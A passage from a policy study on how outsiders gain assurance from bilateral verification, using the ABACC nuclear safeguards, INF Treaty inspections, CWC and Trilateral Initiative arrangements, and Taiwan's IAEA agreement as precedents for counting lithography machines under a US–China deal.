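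Governments and officials abroad praise ABACC. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, credited it with a key role in regional stability when he visited its headquarters, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. But Marzo complains that the IAEA makes too little use of regional inspectors' findings. By his figures, countries in Euratom and ABACC accounted for about 37 percent of the IAEA's safeguards costs in 2023. He says the IAEA never acted on a 1999 expert group's proposals for taking account of regional systems, and has never published the standards a regional system must meet to count as effective.

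Marzo's case for more efficiency is reasonable, since the IAEA's budget is tight and the agency could audit some of ABACC's work statistically instead of repeating it. But the IAEA still sends its own inspectors after three decades without a known scandal. If it stopped, outsiders would lose one of their main reasons for believing ABACC.

### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

In 2004, while preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, Brazil covered the centrifuges with panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them in full. Brazilian officials said they were protecting a valuable design from industrial spies.

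The IAEA had reason to be uneasy. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and pipes carry the gas from one machine to the next. An operator could make bomb material instead of reactor fuel by changing how the machines are connected. Critics abroad also worried that Iran would ask for the same privacy. Late that year, Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise that let inspectors see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the machines themselves.

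Inspectors also check a plant like this by arriving unannounced and wiping surfaces for tiny particles of uranium, which show how highly the plant has enriched it. Tariq Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official and frequent critic of weak safeguards, writes in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Brazil still restricts access to its centrifuges more than Iran did or than Urenco, a European enrichment company, does. But he adds that the IAEA's annual safeguards reports have recorded no failure to verify in Brazil.

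This dispute over what Brazil would show the IAEA suggests that the presence of Argentine inspectors wasn't enough to satisfy outsiders, though it isn't evidence that those inspectors were lenient. Argentina had been learning about Brazil's enrichment work since the 1980s and may have been comfortable with less access than governments that started out suspicious. American and Chinese inspectors might similarly accept restrictions that suited both sides but left Japan uncertain.

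Lithography inspectors could probably accept more secrecy about how the machines work, since they could still count covered machines and match serial numbers. The secrecy would make it harder to check for upgrades.

### The missing Additional Protocol

Brazil and Argentina refused to sign an Additional Protocol, the kind of agreement that gives the IAEA broader powers in the EU to look for undeclared material. Brazil argued that the protocol would further burden countries without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers neglected their promise to disarm, and that the mutual inspections already gave extra assurance.

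In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 46 member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, tightened its rules for selling enrichment technology and equipment for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. It had to decide whether the ABACC arrangement was good enough for a buyer. The members agreed that a buyer needed full IAEA safeguards and either an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", a regional arrangement that the IAEA's Board had approved.

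In *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich say the group's members accepted ABACC as a reason for confidence while they waited for the two countries to sign an Additional Protocol, but did not treat it as equal to a protocol. The words "pending this" support their reading. Goorevich chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, and Carlson had run Australia's safeguards office. By their account, NTI overstates the decision when it describes it as recognising the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the Additional Protocol.

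Their main objection is that ABACC gives extra confidence about declared plants, whereas an Additional Protocol helps the IAEA look for secret ones. With a protocol, the IAEA may be able to tell the rest of the world that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For Brazil and Argentina, it concluded only that the declared material did.

Two other circumstances made it easier for the group to accept ABACC. Brazil and Argentina were members, and the group decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule that shut it out. Both also already had the technology in question, so a sale would add less to what they could do. Jonas and colleagues add that ABACC's joint inspections and long record without problems swayed the members, who did not necessarily have the same confidence in any similar arrangement that might follow.

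Fifteen years later, the temporary solution was still in use. Brazil (2026) told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May that Additional Protocols were voluntary and that its existing system, in which bilateral and international inspections reinforce each other, already provided credible assurances. Brazil is right that the protocols are legally voluntary, but a foreign government worried about secret plants would still learn less from ABACC's system than from an Additional Protocol.

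A bilateral lithography regime would have the same weakness if its inspectors could visit only declared plants.

### Uranium for a submarine

Brazil has been developing a nuclear-powered submarine for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Brazil from acquiring nuclear weapons but allows nuclear engines, even in warships. No navy wants inspectors studying its submarine, so the uranium fuel inside is hard to account for.

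Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets a country use nuclear material for propulsion under "special procedures" agreed with the IAEA. The procedures apply only while the material is used this way. The country must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, but the arrangement cannot give the IAEA classified information about the submarine. The country informs the IAEA of its plans through ABACC, but the arrangement is between the country and the IAEA.

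Rauf thinks the exemption leaves a dangerous gap. Once the fuel is in a submarine, inspectors can't follow it until it comes out again. He expects each of Brazil's submarines to need at least three refuellings, and wants the IAEA to check and seal the fuel each time. He makes similar criticisms of Australia's plan to acquire American and British nuclear submarines, which would use weapon-grade uranium.

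Brazil opened talks on the procedures in December 2021, according to IAEA (2024), and was still consulting the IAEA and ABACC in May 2026. Brazil says the submarine will carry only conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium. It also says that senior officials from both agencies have visited the relevant sites and that the IAEA's Board receives regular reports. Australia has welcomed this cooperation in the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. But Australia needs an arrangement of its own, so it has an interest in judging Brazil's generously.

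The procedures aren't finished, so nobody can yet judge whether they will be lenient. But the long negotiation suggests that the two inspected countries cannot simply settle such an exemption between themselves. The United States and China would probably each want to keep inspectors out of some plants that make military chips. In a purely bilateral deal, they could agree on those exceptions in private, and other countries might never learn how many machines were in those plants.

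### Why the United States and China are a harder case

Brazil and Argentina had both renounced nuclear weapons, so a single bomb in either country would break the agreement. Almost every other government wanted them to keep that promise. The United States and China, by contrast, would keep making chips and would only promise to stay below some number of machines. Japan could fully trust a report that both countries were complying and still think the limit was too high.

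Argentina and Brazil also needed approval from abroad because they wanted foreign technology and membership in the export groups, and suspicion was hindering their access to both. The United States and China are less vulnerable to such pressure. Their dependence on Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips gives other countries some leverage, but either power could punish a small country for using it.

Brazil would have had no veto if the IAEA's Board had reported it to the Security Council, but the United States and China each have one, so the Council couldn't punish either country without that country's consent. An outside inspectorate could still embarrass them by publishing its doubts, which might be worth a lot.

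ABACC also began after relations had improved. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in Argentina and Brazil, and their officials had been visiting each other's nuclear sites for years. Washington and Beijing would start with much more suspicion. That suspicion might make their inspectors stricter than ABACC's, which would weaken the charge of leniency, but it would also make it harder to agree on access.

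Finally, Brazil and Argentina could bring in the IAEA, which already had trained staff, laboratories, and a standard agreement to adapt. No similar body exists for lithography machines. In August, ABACC (2026) was still presenting its model as a possible reference for other regions, but no other pair of rivals has yet copied it, even for nuclear material.

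## How were outsiders assured when great powers verified each other?

Near the end of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow began inspecting each other's missiles. No international inspectorate checked their findings, although their allies had a great deal at stake in the results. The two powers tried, with less success, to bring international inspectors into later agreements on chemical weapons and bomb material.

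### Soviet inspectors at NATO bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Only the two superpowers signed it, but many of the missiles were in other countries. All the deployed American missiles were in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, and a base in the Netherlands was due to receive some. The Soviet Union kept part of its force in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

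According to Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Soviets had wanted a multilateral treaty because it would have forced West Germany to scrap some Pershing missiles of its own. Washington insisted on a bilateral one to keep strategic questions under national control. Chancellor Helmut Kohl broke the deadlock by promising to scrap the West German missiles voluntarily. The treaty's inspectors did not verify this or the scrapping of similar missiles belonging to Soviet allies, and Bulgaria still had some of those in 2002.

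The two parties inspected each other thoroughly. They exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, and in July and August 1988 inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. Later, inspectors watched the other side blow up, crush or burn the missiles. For a short-notice inspection, a team gave 16 hours' warning before landing and didn't have to name the site until it had arrived in the country. At one missile factory in each country, up to 30 inspectors stayed outside the gates year-round and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. By the end of May 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles and carried out more than 630 inspections.

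The United States couldn't let Soviet officers into a Belgian air base without Belgium's permission. Three days after the treaty, it signed a second agreement with the five allies that had bases. The US Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* gives the full text, which allowed the inspections and gave the hosts some rights:

- A host saw the names of the Soviet inspectors in advance, though it could object only to people with a criminal record or a past expulsion.
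- It could nominate some of the escorts, choose the route from the airport to the base, and examine the inspectors' equipment together with the Americans.
- If it asked, the United States had to brief it after each inspection.
- The United States could not propose or accept changes to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts unless they agreed.

The hosts took on no obligations to the Soviet Union. The United States remained fully responsible for the inspections and promised to use its own treaty rights to protect the hosts' rights if they asked.

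### What the hosts learned

Belgian escorts could watch Soviet inspectors count American missiles in Belgium. But the threat to Belgium came from Soviet missiles, and the agreement gave Belgium no right to know what American inspectors had found in the Soviet Union. The briefings it received came from the Americans and were about visits to American bases. Inspectors on both sides had to keep what they learned confidential. They could list missiles, measurements and unresolved questions in their reports, but could not judge whether a country was keeping the treaty. Only the two governments could judge that, so a Belgian minister who wanted to know whether the Soviets were complying had to ask Washington.

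After reunification in October 1990, Germany observed inspections by both sides. Former Soviet bases in the east were now on its territory, so German officials escorted American inspectors there as well as Soviet inspectors in the west. Germany's verification centre recorded 74 inspections at 12 sites between 1989 and 1998.

Countries without bases were worse off. The Soviet Union kept about a third of these missiles and launchers east of the Urals, partly to threaten China. China had no role in the inspections. American teams used an air base near Tokyo on their way to the eastern Soviet Union, but the treaty gave Japan no right to their findings either.

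Outsiders did get the declared numbers and could learn from them. In their declaration to the Soviet Union, the Americans listed 120 Pershing II missiles at their West German bases and 12 more in storage nearby. The official figure had been 108, and some members of the West German government were worried to learn of the difference.

People living near the bases could also see that they were closing. The treaty required each side to leave demolished structures visible for up to six months so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. Anyone else with satellite images could see them too.

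Richter's detailed history mentions no allied complaint about the findings, so the allies probably trusted them. They had several reasons besides the inspections. The treaty banned these missiles completely, so a single one found after 1991 would have been a violation, and a complete ban is easier to check than a limit on numbers. Relations between the superpowers were also improving quickly, and one of the two inspecting governments was the allies' protector.

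On-site inspections under the treaty ended in May 2001, after 13 years. Each country then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to tell whether the other was complying.

### The 9M729

Russia probably began secretly developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised the tests. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might have been legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. To prove the violation, American analysts had to show that both tests used the same missile.

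The United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Russia in 2013. American officials told NATO allies in January 2014, and in July the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

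Washington therefore suspected a violation for about six years before it told the public. It may have spent much of that time making sure, and it had sources to protect. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the Americans had detected the missile. But a Dutch official who took Washington's silence in 2012 to mean that Russia was complying would have been wrong.

The accusation, when it came, included no evidence and didn't name the missile. The Berlin research institute SWP noted that Washington had still not submitted any evidence even after Moscow admitted that the missile existed. The allies moved slowly:

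| | What Washington did | What the allies did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–16 | Accused Russia in public | Called on Russia to comply, in general terms |
| Late 2017 | Named the missile and briefed allied defence ministers | Said that a Russian missile raised "serious concerns" |
| July 2018 | Kept up the accusation | Said that Russia was probably violating the treaty |
| November 2018 | Explained the tests and briefed NATO officials | The Netherlands announced its own confirmation |
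| 4 December 2018 | Gave Russia 60 days to comply | All 29 NATO members, including the United States, agreed that Russia had broken the treaty |

In their final statement, which the UK government published as *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*, the allies said they "have concluded" that the 9M729 violated the treaty. This was nearly four and a half years after the public accusation. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019 that it was leaving, and the treaty ended that August.

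### What moved the allies?

On 27 November 2018 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote to parliament that the Netherlands could independently confirm the violation. Their letter, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2018), said that Russia had developed the missile and was bringing it into service, but gave no details of the intelligence.

Two days later, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then a member of parliament and now the trade minister fighting the MATCH Act, asked whether the Netherlands had gathered this information itself or had checked someone else's. According to the debate record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019), Foreign Minister Stef Blok replied that the Dutch intelligence services had independent information. He refused to say more because that would reveal how they worked.

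Sjoerdsma was right to ask. If every ally had examined the same American file, the statement by NATO's 29 governments would have rested on a single set of evidence, and any mistake in it could have misled them all. German intelligence found the American evidence convincing, which was useful support, but separate Dutch information could have better protected Germany against an error in the original data.

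The Dutch also had reason to hope that the Americans were wrong, because they wanted to save the treaty and a confirmed violation made that harder. This made their announcement more credible. For a country outside NATO, though, it was still a claim based on secret evidence.

By then Washington was sharing more. NATO warned of "serious concerns" in December 2017 after a briefing by the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, RFE/RL reported. Coats travelled to Brussels in late November 2018 to meet allied defence and intelligence officials, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. Der Spiegel, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Americans had shared satellite images of a test flight and evidence about the companies that built the missile. *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*, from Johnson's Russia List, relays that report and adds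 that the Netherlands would be the first ally to back the American claim publicly with its own findings.

Russia also damaged its own case. It denied that the missile existed until the Americans published its name, then admitted having it but said it flew less than 480 kilometres. Even a government that had never seen an American satellite picture could notice this change.

The allies also had political reasons for their timing. *NATO's Stance in the INF Treaty Crisis*, from the Polish research institute PISM, infers from NATO's cautious wording that doubts about American intelligence lasted until December 2018. But it adds that many allies feared strong support for Washington would encourage a military response, worsening tensions with Russia and proving unpopular at home. The Arms Control Association's *The INF Treaty* says the European allies also kept quiet because none of them belonged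 to the treaty, so none felt entitled to press either side in public.

In October 2018 President Trump announced, without consulting NATO, that the United States would leave the treaty. Germany and France openly criticised the move. In December Washington agreed to wait 60 days, partly in response to the allies, and on the same day they unanimously endorsed its accusation. The timing looks a little like a trade, with the allies supporting Washington in exchange for a last chance to save the treaty.

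Both the evidence and the politics probably mattered. The Dutch announcement suggests that evidence was important to at least one government, because the ministers could have supported an ally without claiming their own confirmation. But the allies might have taken longer to agree if Trump had not threatened to leave. Similarly, Japan or South Korea might believe an American report about Chinese lithography machines and still avoid saying so, or endorse it for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

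In January 2019, Russia tried to persuade outsiders itself by displaying the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. American and NATO officials stayed away, calling it a public relations event. They had good reason to be unimpressed, since looking at a canister doesn't show how far the missile can fly. Russia had also reportedly offered to demonstrate that the missile couldn't reach the banned range if the Americans did something similar for their missile-defence launchers in Romania. Washington rejected the offer and insisted that Russia destroy the missile.

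Richter points out that by this time the two countries no longer had data from joint inspections that might have settled such questions. The UK government (2019) similarly agreed with a parliamentary committee that continuing verification helps to build trust. Both are probably right, although the old inspections might not have caught the 9M729. In their last ten years, the short-notice visits only checked that former bases and support sites had stayed closed. Inspectors could have found nothing wrong at those places every year while Russia developed a new missile elsewhere.

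### When an international inspectorate can do less

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stockpiles, had already signed an agreement with each other in June 1990 to stop making chemical weapons, destroy most of their stocks, and inspect each other. Sending a full OPCW team to the same places as well seemed wasteful.

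Article IV(13) of the convention was written with this agreement in mind. It tells the OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 member countries sit, to limit the organisation to "complementary" inspection if the Council considers that:

1. the bilateral agreement's verification rules are consistent with the convention's;
2. the way the parties carry it out gives sufficient assurance that they are complying with the convention;
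3. the parties keep the OPCW fully informed about their verification activities.

If American inspectors were at a Russian site every day, watching workers destroy nerve-gas shells, the Council could let the OPCW read the American reports and send a team occasionally instead of keeping its own inspectors there. Russia would still have to declare its whole stockpile to the OPCW, which would have the right to monitor how the bilateral agreement was working.

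The two powers would therefore have done most of the inspecting, but other countries would have decided whether that was enough. The OPCW would have carried out full inspections unless its Council was satisfied. This is a better starting point for outsiders than a bilateral deal, where they would have to persuade the parties to add a check later.

The third condition is weaker than it looks because both governments could leave a violation out of their reports. The OPCW's right to monitor would help only if its inspectors went to the site of the violation and had enough access to detect it.

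Nobody tested the arrangement because the bilateral agreement never took effect. The two countries couldn't settle how to carry it out, and Russia was struggling with the cost of destroying its weapons. In 1996 the Russian prime minister told Washington that the agreement was no longer useful. When the convention took effect in April 1997, the OPCW had to inspect both stockpiles in full. It verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in 2017 and of the American one in 2023.

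Other countries lost little when the bilateral agreement failed, because the convention already provided for full inspection. But we don't know how strict the Council would have been. If it had refused to accept the two powers' inspections, it would have been telling them that it did not trust their word, and some Council members depended on one or the other for protection.

### Measuring a bomb part through a closed box

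In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons they no longer needed. IAEA inspectors could assure the rest of the world that this material would not go back into bombs, but some of it was still in weapon parts. Ordinary measurements of those parts could reveal how the weapons worked to inspectors from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others build a bomb.

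The three parties' answer was a measuring system with an "information barrier". For plutonium, it worked roughly like this:

1. An operator puts a closed container into the system, which measures the radiation coming from it.
2. A computer behind the barrier compares the measurements with limits that everyone has agreed beforehand.
3. The inspector sees only a red or green light for each question. Is there plutonium inside? Is it weapon-grade, for example with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239? Does it weigh more than an agreed minimum?
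4. The system discards the detailed measurements.

The lights give a lower limit on the total:

minimum plutonium verified = containers that pass × minimum mass per container

If 1,000 containers pass and the agreed minimum is two kilograms, inspectors know that the containers hold at least two tonnes of plutonium in total. They don't learn whether a particular container holds two kilograms or four, or how much plutonium the country has kept elsewhere. The system could show that a country had given something up, but a limit on lithography machines requires inspectors to show that the country has no machines beyond the limit.

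The host country might fear that the inspection equipment would leak secrets, so its experts would want to examine it before and after every use. The inspectors might fear that those experts had rigged it to show a green light for an empty box. To reduce the risk of rigging, inspectors can choose at random between identical units, put seals on the equipment, and test it with a plutonium source that isn't secret. None of these precautions is perfect, and inspectors depend on them more when the host has more access to the equipment.

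American scientists demonstrated working prototypes at Los Alamos, and the three parties drafted a model legal agreement. They expected to use the system at places such as the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a fortified store at Mayak in Russia, which the United States helped pay for. Russian scientists built their own version at Sarov after the initiative ended.

In September 2002 the parties declared the work complete, but neither the United States nor Russia signed an agreement to use it. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, who had started the project, had left office, and their successors were less interested in it. The governments also hadn't settled how much material to include, how long it would stay under inspection, or who would pay.

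The technology was probably good enough for a first inspection, though the IAEA could have asked for better protection against tampering. The bigger obstacle was that no treaty required either government to put this material under IAEA inspection, and other countries had little to offer or threaten to make them do so. Six years of work gave outsiders a promising design but no inspection findings.

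The United States had already let the IAEA inspect some surplus material that wasn't in a secret form. From 1994 it put about 12 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium at American sites under IAEA safeguards, under a much earlier offer it had made to other countries during the debate over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Nuclear powers invite the inspectors in

In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspecting only countries without nuclear weapons was unfair to their industries. Their companies would have to spend time and money on inspections and might lose trade secrets, while their American competitors would not be inspected.

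President Johnson responded in December 1967, a few weeks before the superpowers presented the final safeguards article, by offering to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, and the other three nuclear powers eventually followed. The resulting contracts are called voluntary offer agreements. According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019), Britain's was the first to take effect, in August 1978, and Euratom, which was already inspecting British civil plants, was also a party. Sudakovova stresses that these agreements cover only plants the country allows the IAEA to inspect.

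The American and Chinese versions differ quite a lot:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1980 | 1989 |
| Plants the IAEA may choose from | Civil plants, except those with direct national security significance | Civil plants that China puts on a list |
| Length of the list | A few hundred plants | Much shorter |
| Additional Protocol | Since 2009, with an exception for national security | Since 2002, mainly covering nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons |

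The American offer is broader because almost every civil plant is eligible unless Washington excludes it for security reasons, while a plant in China is eligible only if Beijing lists it. The difference is smaller in practice because the IAEA inspects only a handful of plants in either country. It has a limited budget and would rather spend it where diverting uranium would break the treaty. Both governments can also take plants or material out of the arrangement.

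These inspections could never show whether the United States or China was making nuclear weapons, because the treaty allows both countries to have them and the inspections don't cover their weapons plants. The IAEA's yearly conclusions about the two countries apply only to the material the agency safeguarded in the plants it selected. A Japanese official reading its report might learn that the uranium at one Chinese enrichment plant was accounted for, but would learn nothing about a plant China had left off the list.

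The offers did more to answer the complaint about fairness. They showed West German and Japanese companies that American plants could face the same inspectors, and they made it harder for Washington to call such inspections intolerable. But their American competitors still had a much lighter burden, because the IAEA never inspected most eligible plants. If the United States and China offered to open a few lithography plants that they chose themselves, South Korea might find it easier to accept inspectors at Samsung, but it would have little more reason to believe the count of Chinese machines.

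## How could Taiwan be included?

Any global count of lithography machines has to include Taiwan, because TSMC probably runs the world's largest EUV fleet there. But China claims the island as its territory and objects when anyone treats it as a state. Most countries do not recognise Taiwan's government, and the UN and most bodies linked to it exclude Taiwan. A lithography agreement would therefore have to cover Taiwan's machines even though Taiwan could not sign it in the usual way.

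The negotiators would also have to decide whose total those machines count toward. If they took Beijing's claim to Taiwan literally, the machines would use up China's limit while making advanced chips that China mostly can't buy. Counting them all as American would also be wrong, since TSMC has customers elsewhere. One solution is to divide the machines according to who buys their output. If Taiwan had 120 EUV machines and American companies took 60 percent of their exposures (both numbers are invented), 72 machines would count toward the American total. This would require TSMC's customer records and a separate heading for Taiwan that Beijing could tolerate. The IAEA has had a similar arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear material since 1971.

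### An agreement signed three days early

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing. On 6 December the IAEA, the United States and the government in Taipei, which calls itself the Republic of China, signed an agreement on inspections. Three days later the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a Romanian resolution that recognised Beijing and excluded Taipei's representatives.

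Washington was involved because it had supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material since 1955, on terms that let Americans inspect them. Specialists call the new agreement INFCIRC/158. The text, in IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), sets up this system:

- **Reporting.** Taipei and Washington jointly tell the IAEA about transfers between them, and each reports the plutonium and similar material it produces from them. The IAEA keeps an inventory for each government.
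- **Inspection.** The IAEA inspects, and the United States suspends its own right to inspect anything on Taipei's inventory.
- **Results.** Both governments receive both inventories every 12 months, or sooner if either asks. If the IAEA's Board finds a violation, the agency must promptly tell both.
- **Failure.** If the IAEA can't do its job for some item, that item comes off the inventory and the American right to inspect it revives. The IAEA may give Washington the information it needs to use that right.
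- **Ending it.** Any party can leave on six months' notice, though safeguards continue on some of the most sensitive material.

*The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 1969) sets out a separate agreement between the IAEA and Taipei alone, covering a research reactor Taiwan was buying from Canada.

The IAEA now treats its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental. When it wanted the broader powers of an Additional Protocol there in 1998, it exchanged letters with Taiwan's nuclear regulator instead of signing a new treaty. The regulator has kept a liaison expert at Taiwan's unofficial mission in Austria since 1995, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*.

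The IAEA is careful about how it refers to Taiwan. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in the main text and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The next footnote disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any country or territory. The IAEA's yearly safeguards conclusions use the same formula. Taipei's regulator describes INFCIRC/158 as an agreement between the IAEA, the Republic of China and the United States.

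The inspectors have kept working despite all this. They spent 68 person-days in Taiwan in the first half of 2025, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, and some of the visits were unannounced. In May they were at the Maanshan power station the day after Taiwan began shutting down its last reactor there.

### What Beijing tolerated

Beijing didn't agree to any of this at first. Romania was friendly with China and followed the dispute closely, so its secret papers give a partial view of how the IAEA got its way. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) believed the agency had published INFCIRC/158 under American pressure, and had waited until after a Board meeting in February so that nobody could debate it there. Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, told his ministry that by April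 the IAEA was willing to inspect quietly while giving Beijing all the details. He added that the agency's legal director, who was Japanese, thought stopping the inspections would endanger Japan.

*Proposal from Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu to Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ecobescu, 1972) lists the IAEA's official reasons for continuing inspections in Taiwan. The agency had signed the agreements before excluding Taipei, it could inspect countries that weren't members, and nobody had told it to stop. Canada also required IAEA inspection of the reactor it was supplying.

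Canada then sought Beijing's tacit approval but didn't get it. A Chinese diplomat told the Romanians that his government rejected any further contact between the IAEA and Taiwan, according to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972). But inspectors had already visited the unfinished reactor that October, and inspections continued even after China joined the IAEA in 1984.

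Beijing had good reasons to tolerate IAEA inspections in Taiwan. A Taiwanese nuclear bomb would have been much worse, and if the IAEA had left, American inspectors could have taken over much of its work.

A lithography inspectorate would find it harder than the IAEA did to ignore a Chinese refusal. China was outside the IAEA in 1972, but it would be one of the two founders of a lithography regime and could reject the whole deal. But Beijing would also have a reason to accept an awkward footnote about Taiwan, because it would want someone to count the TSMC machines that American AI companies depend on.

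### The reactor and the defector

The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) reported that IAEA officials worried the Canadian reactor would let Taiwan produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb.

They were right to worry, because Taiwan's military had begun secret weapons research after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and the reactor became part of it. In 1976 American officials suspected Taiwanese scientists of working on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. That September, Taiwan promised the United States not to do any reprocessing work. The Americans weren't satisfied, and in 1977 they pressed Taiwan to shut down the reactor temporarily and dismantle its reprocessing equipment.

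Weapon-related work continued in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of the institute that ran the reactor, fled to the United States after years of informing the CIA. Washington demanded that the reactor close for good, and Taipei gave in. Inspectors still check the site, and spent two person-days there in May 2025.

The IAEA's Board never found Taiwan in violation. The agency's inspectors made it harder to divert plutonium, but in 1988 the crucial evidence came from a spy, and the pressure to stop came from the United States, which supplied Taiwan's weapons and much of its reactor fuel. So a patron can stop a violation that inspectors alone might not.

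But Washington was enforcing a rule it wanted Taiwan to follow. Under a lithography deal, it would be vouching for its most important chip supplier, and any wafers TSMC made above the limit might well end up in American data centres. Beijing would have good reason not to rely on Washington's word alone for the count in Taiwan.

Because Taiwan depends on American protection, Washington could press it to open TSMC's plants to inspectors on terms already settled with Beijing. If Washington then hid a Chinese violation, Taiwan would have no comparable leverage to make it disclose the violation.

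### Three routes for lithography

Inspections of chip plants in Taiwan would tell Taiwan nothing about plants in mainland China. INFCIRC/158, a nuclear safeguards agreement, entitles Taiwan to see its own inventory and the US inventory, but the latter lists only items connected with Taiwan, and neither covers mainland China. A lithography agreement would have to give Taiwan a separate right to see the findings from US–China verification.

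#### An agreement with the United States

The simplest approach would be to copy INFCIRC/158, with a new lithography inspectorate in the IAEA's place. Without such a body, American inspectors could count the machines under an agreement between the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, TECRO. The two offices have done the work of embassies since Washington switched recognition to Beijing in 1979.

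The US and Taiwan are used to practical arrangements of this kind. A list of American agreements on govinfo, the US government's publications site, includes a 1993 deal on inspecting fruit and vegetables. The US Department of Agriculture's inspection service made it with a Taiwanese fruit marketing cooperative, which Taiwan's agriculture council supervised. Inspecting lithography machines would be far more sensitive, but the legal method could be much the same.

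Taiwan would see the results for its own plants and could ask for American records showing where its chips went. It would learn only what Washington chose to share about China, unless it obtained a right to briefings in exchange for opening its plants. NATO host countries had a right to briefings under the INF arrangements, but only about visits to bases on their own soil. Beijing might also insist that American findings stay confidential. If Washington could leave the arrangement on six months' notice, as it can leave INFCIRC/158, it could offer to withdraw as a concession to Beijing.

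#### Taking part as an economy

Taiwan belongs to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, as "Chinese Taipei". The forum calls its members economies instead of countries, so China can take part alongside Taiwan without recognising it as a country. Taiwan's president does not attend the leaders' meetings and sends an envoy instead. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, has been the envoy several times.

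The commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific is a closer precedent than APEC, which inspects nothing. The commission sets binding rules, and Taiwan, as a "fishing entity", takes part in its decisions alongside China. A lithography body could similarly admit "chipmaking economies".

This would give Taiwan the most information, because it could receive the same reports as Japan or the Netherlands and question the inspectors about them. It is also the option Beijing would be most likely to block or reverse. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

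#### Reports from TSMC

TSMC could submit its own figures on how many machines of each model it has, how many exposures they made, and what share of its wafers was for customers in each country. No government in Taiwan would have to sign anything. The company could leave out which building each machine was in. This would ease the fear that the list might help an attacker choose targets, but it would also make the figures harder for inspectors to check.

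The bilateral regime would already cover some of TSMC's machines because the company has plants in both countries. Chinese inspectors would count its machines in Arizona, and American inspectors would count those in Nanjing. The inspectors could test TSMC's reporting at these plants before relying on its figures for Taiwan.

One problem with relying on TSMC's figures is that the company guards its customers' secrets. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for supply-chain data in 2021, TSMC responded without giving details about individual customers. Its figures would also miss other companies' machines in Taiwan, such as those of UMC and the American memory maker Micron.

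TSMC would receive nothing about China in return for its data, and neither would the government in Taipei.

| Route | What Taiwan would learn about China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the United States | What Washington shares or has promised to share | Washington can limit or end it |
| Taking part as an economy | The same as other members | Beijing can block it |
| Reports from TSMC | Nothing | Hard to check, and leaves out other companies |

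The most realistic arrangement is probably for companies to report the data for the count, and for the United States to give Taipei a right to briefings on China in a written agreement. Taiwan would still rely on Washington for those briefings.

### What Taipei heard from Shenzhen

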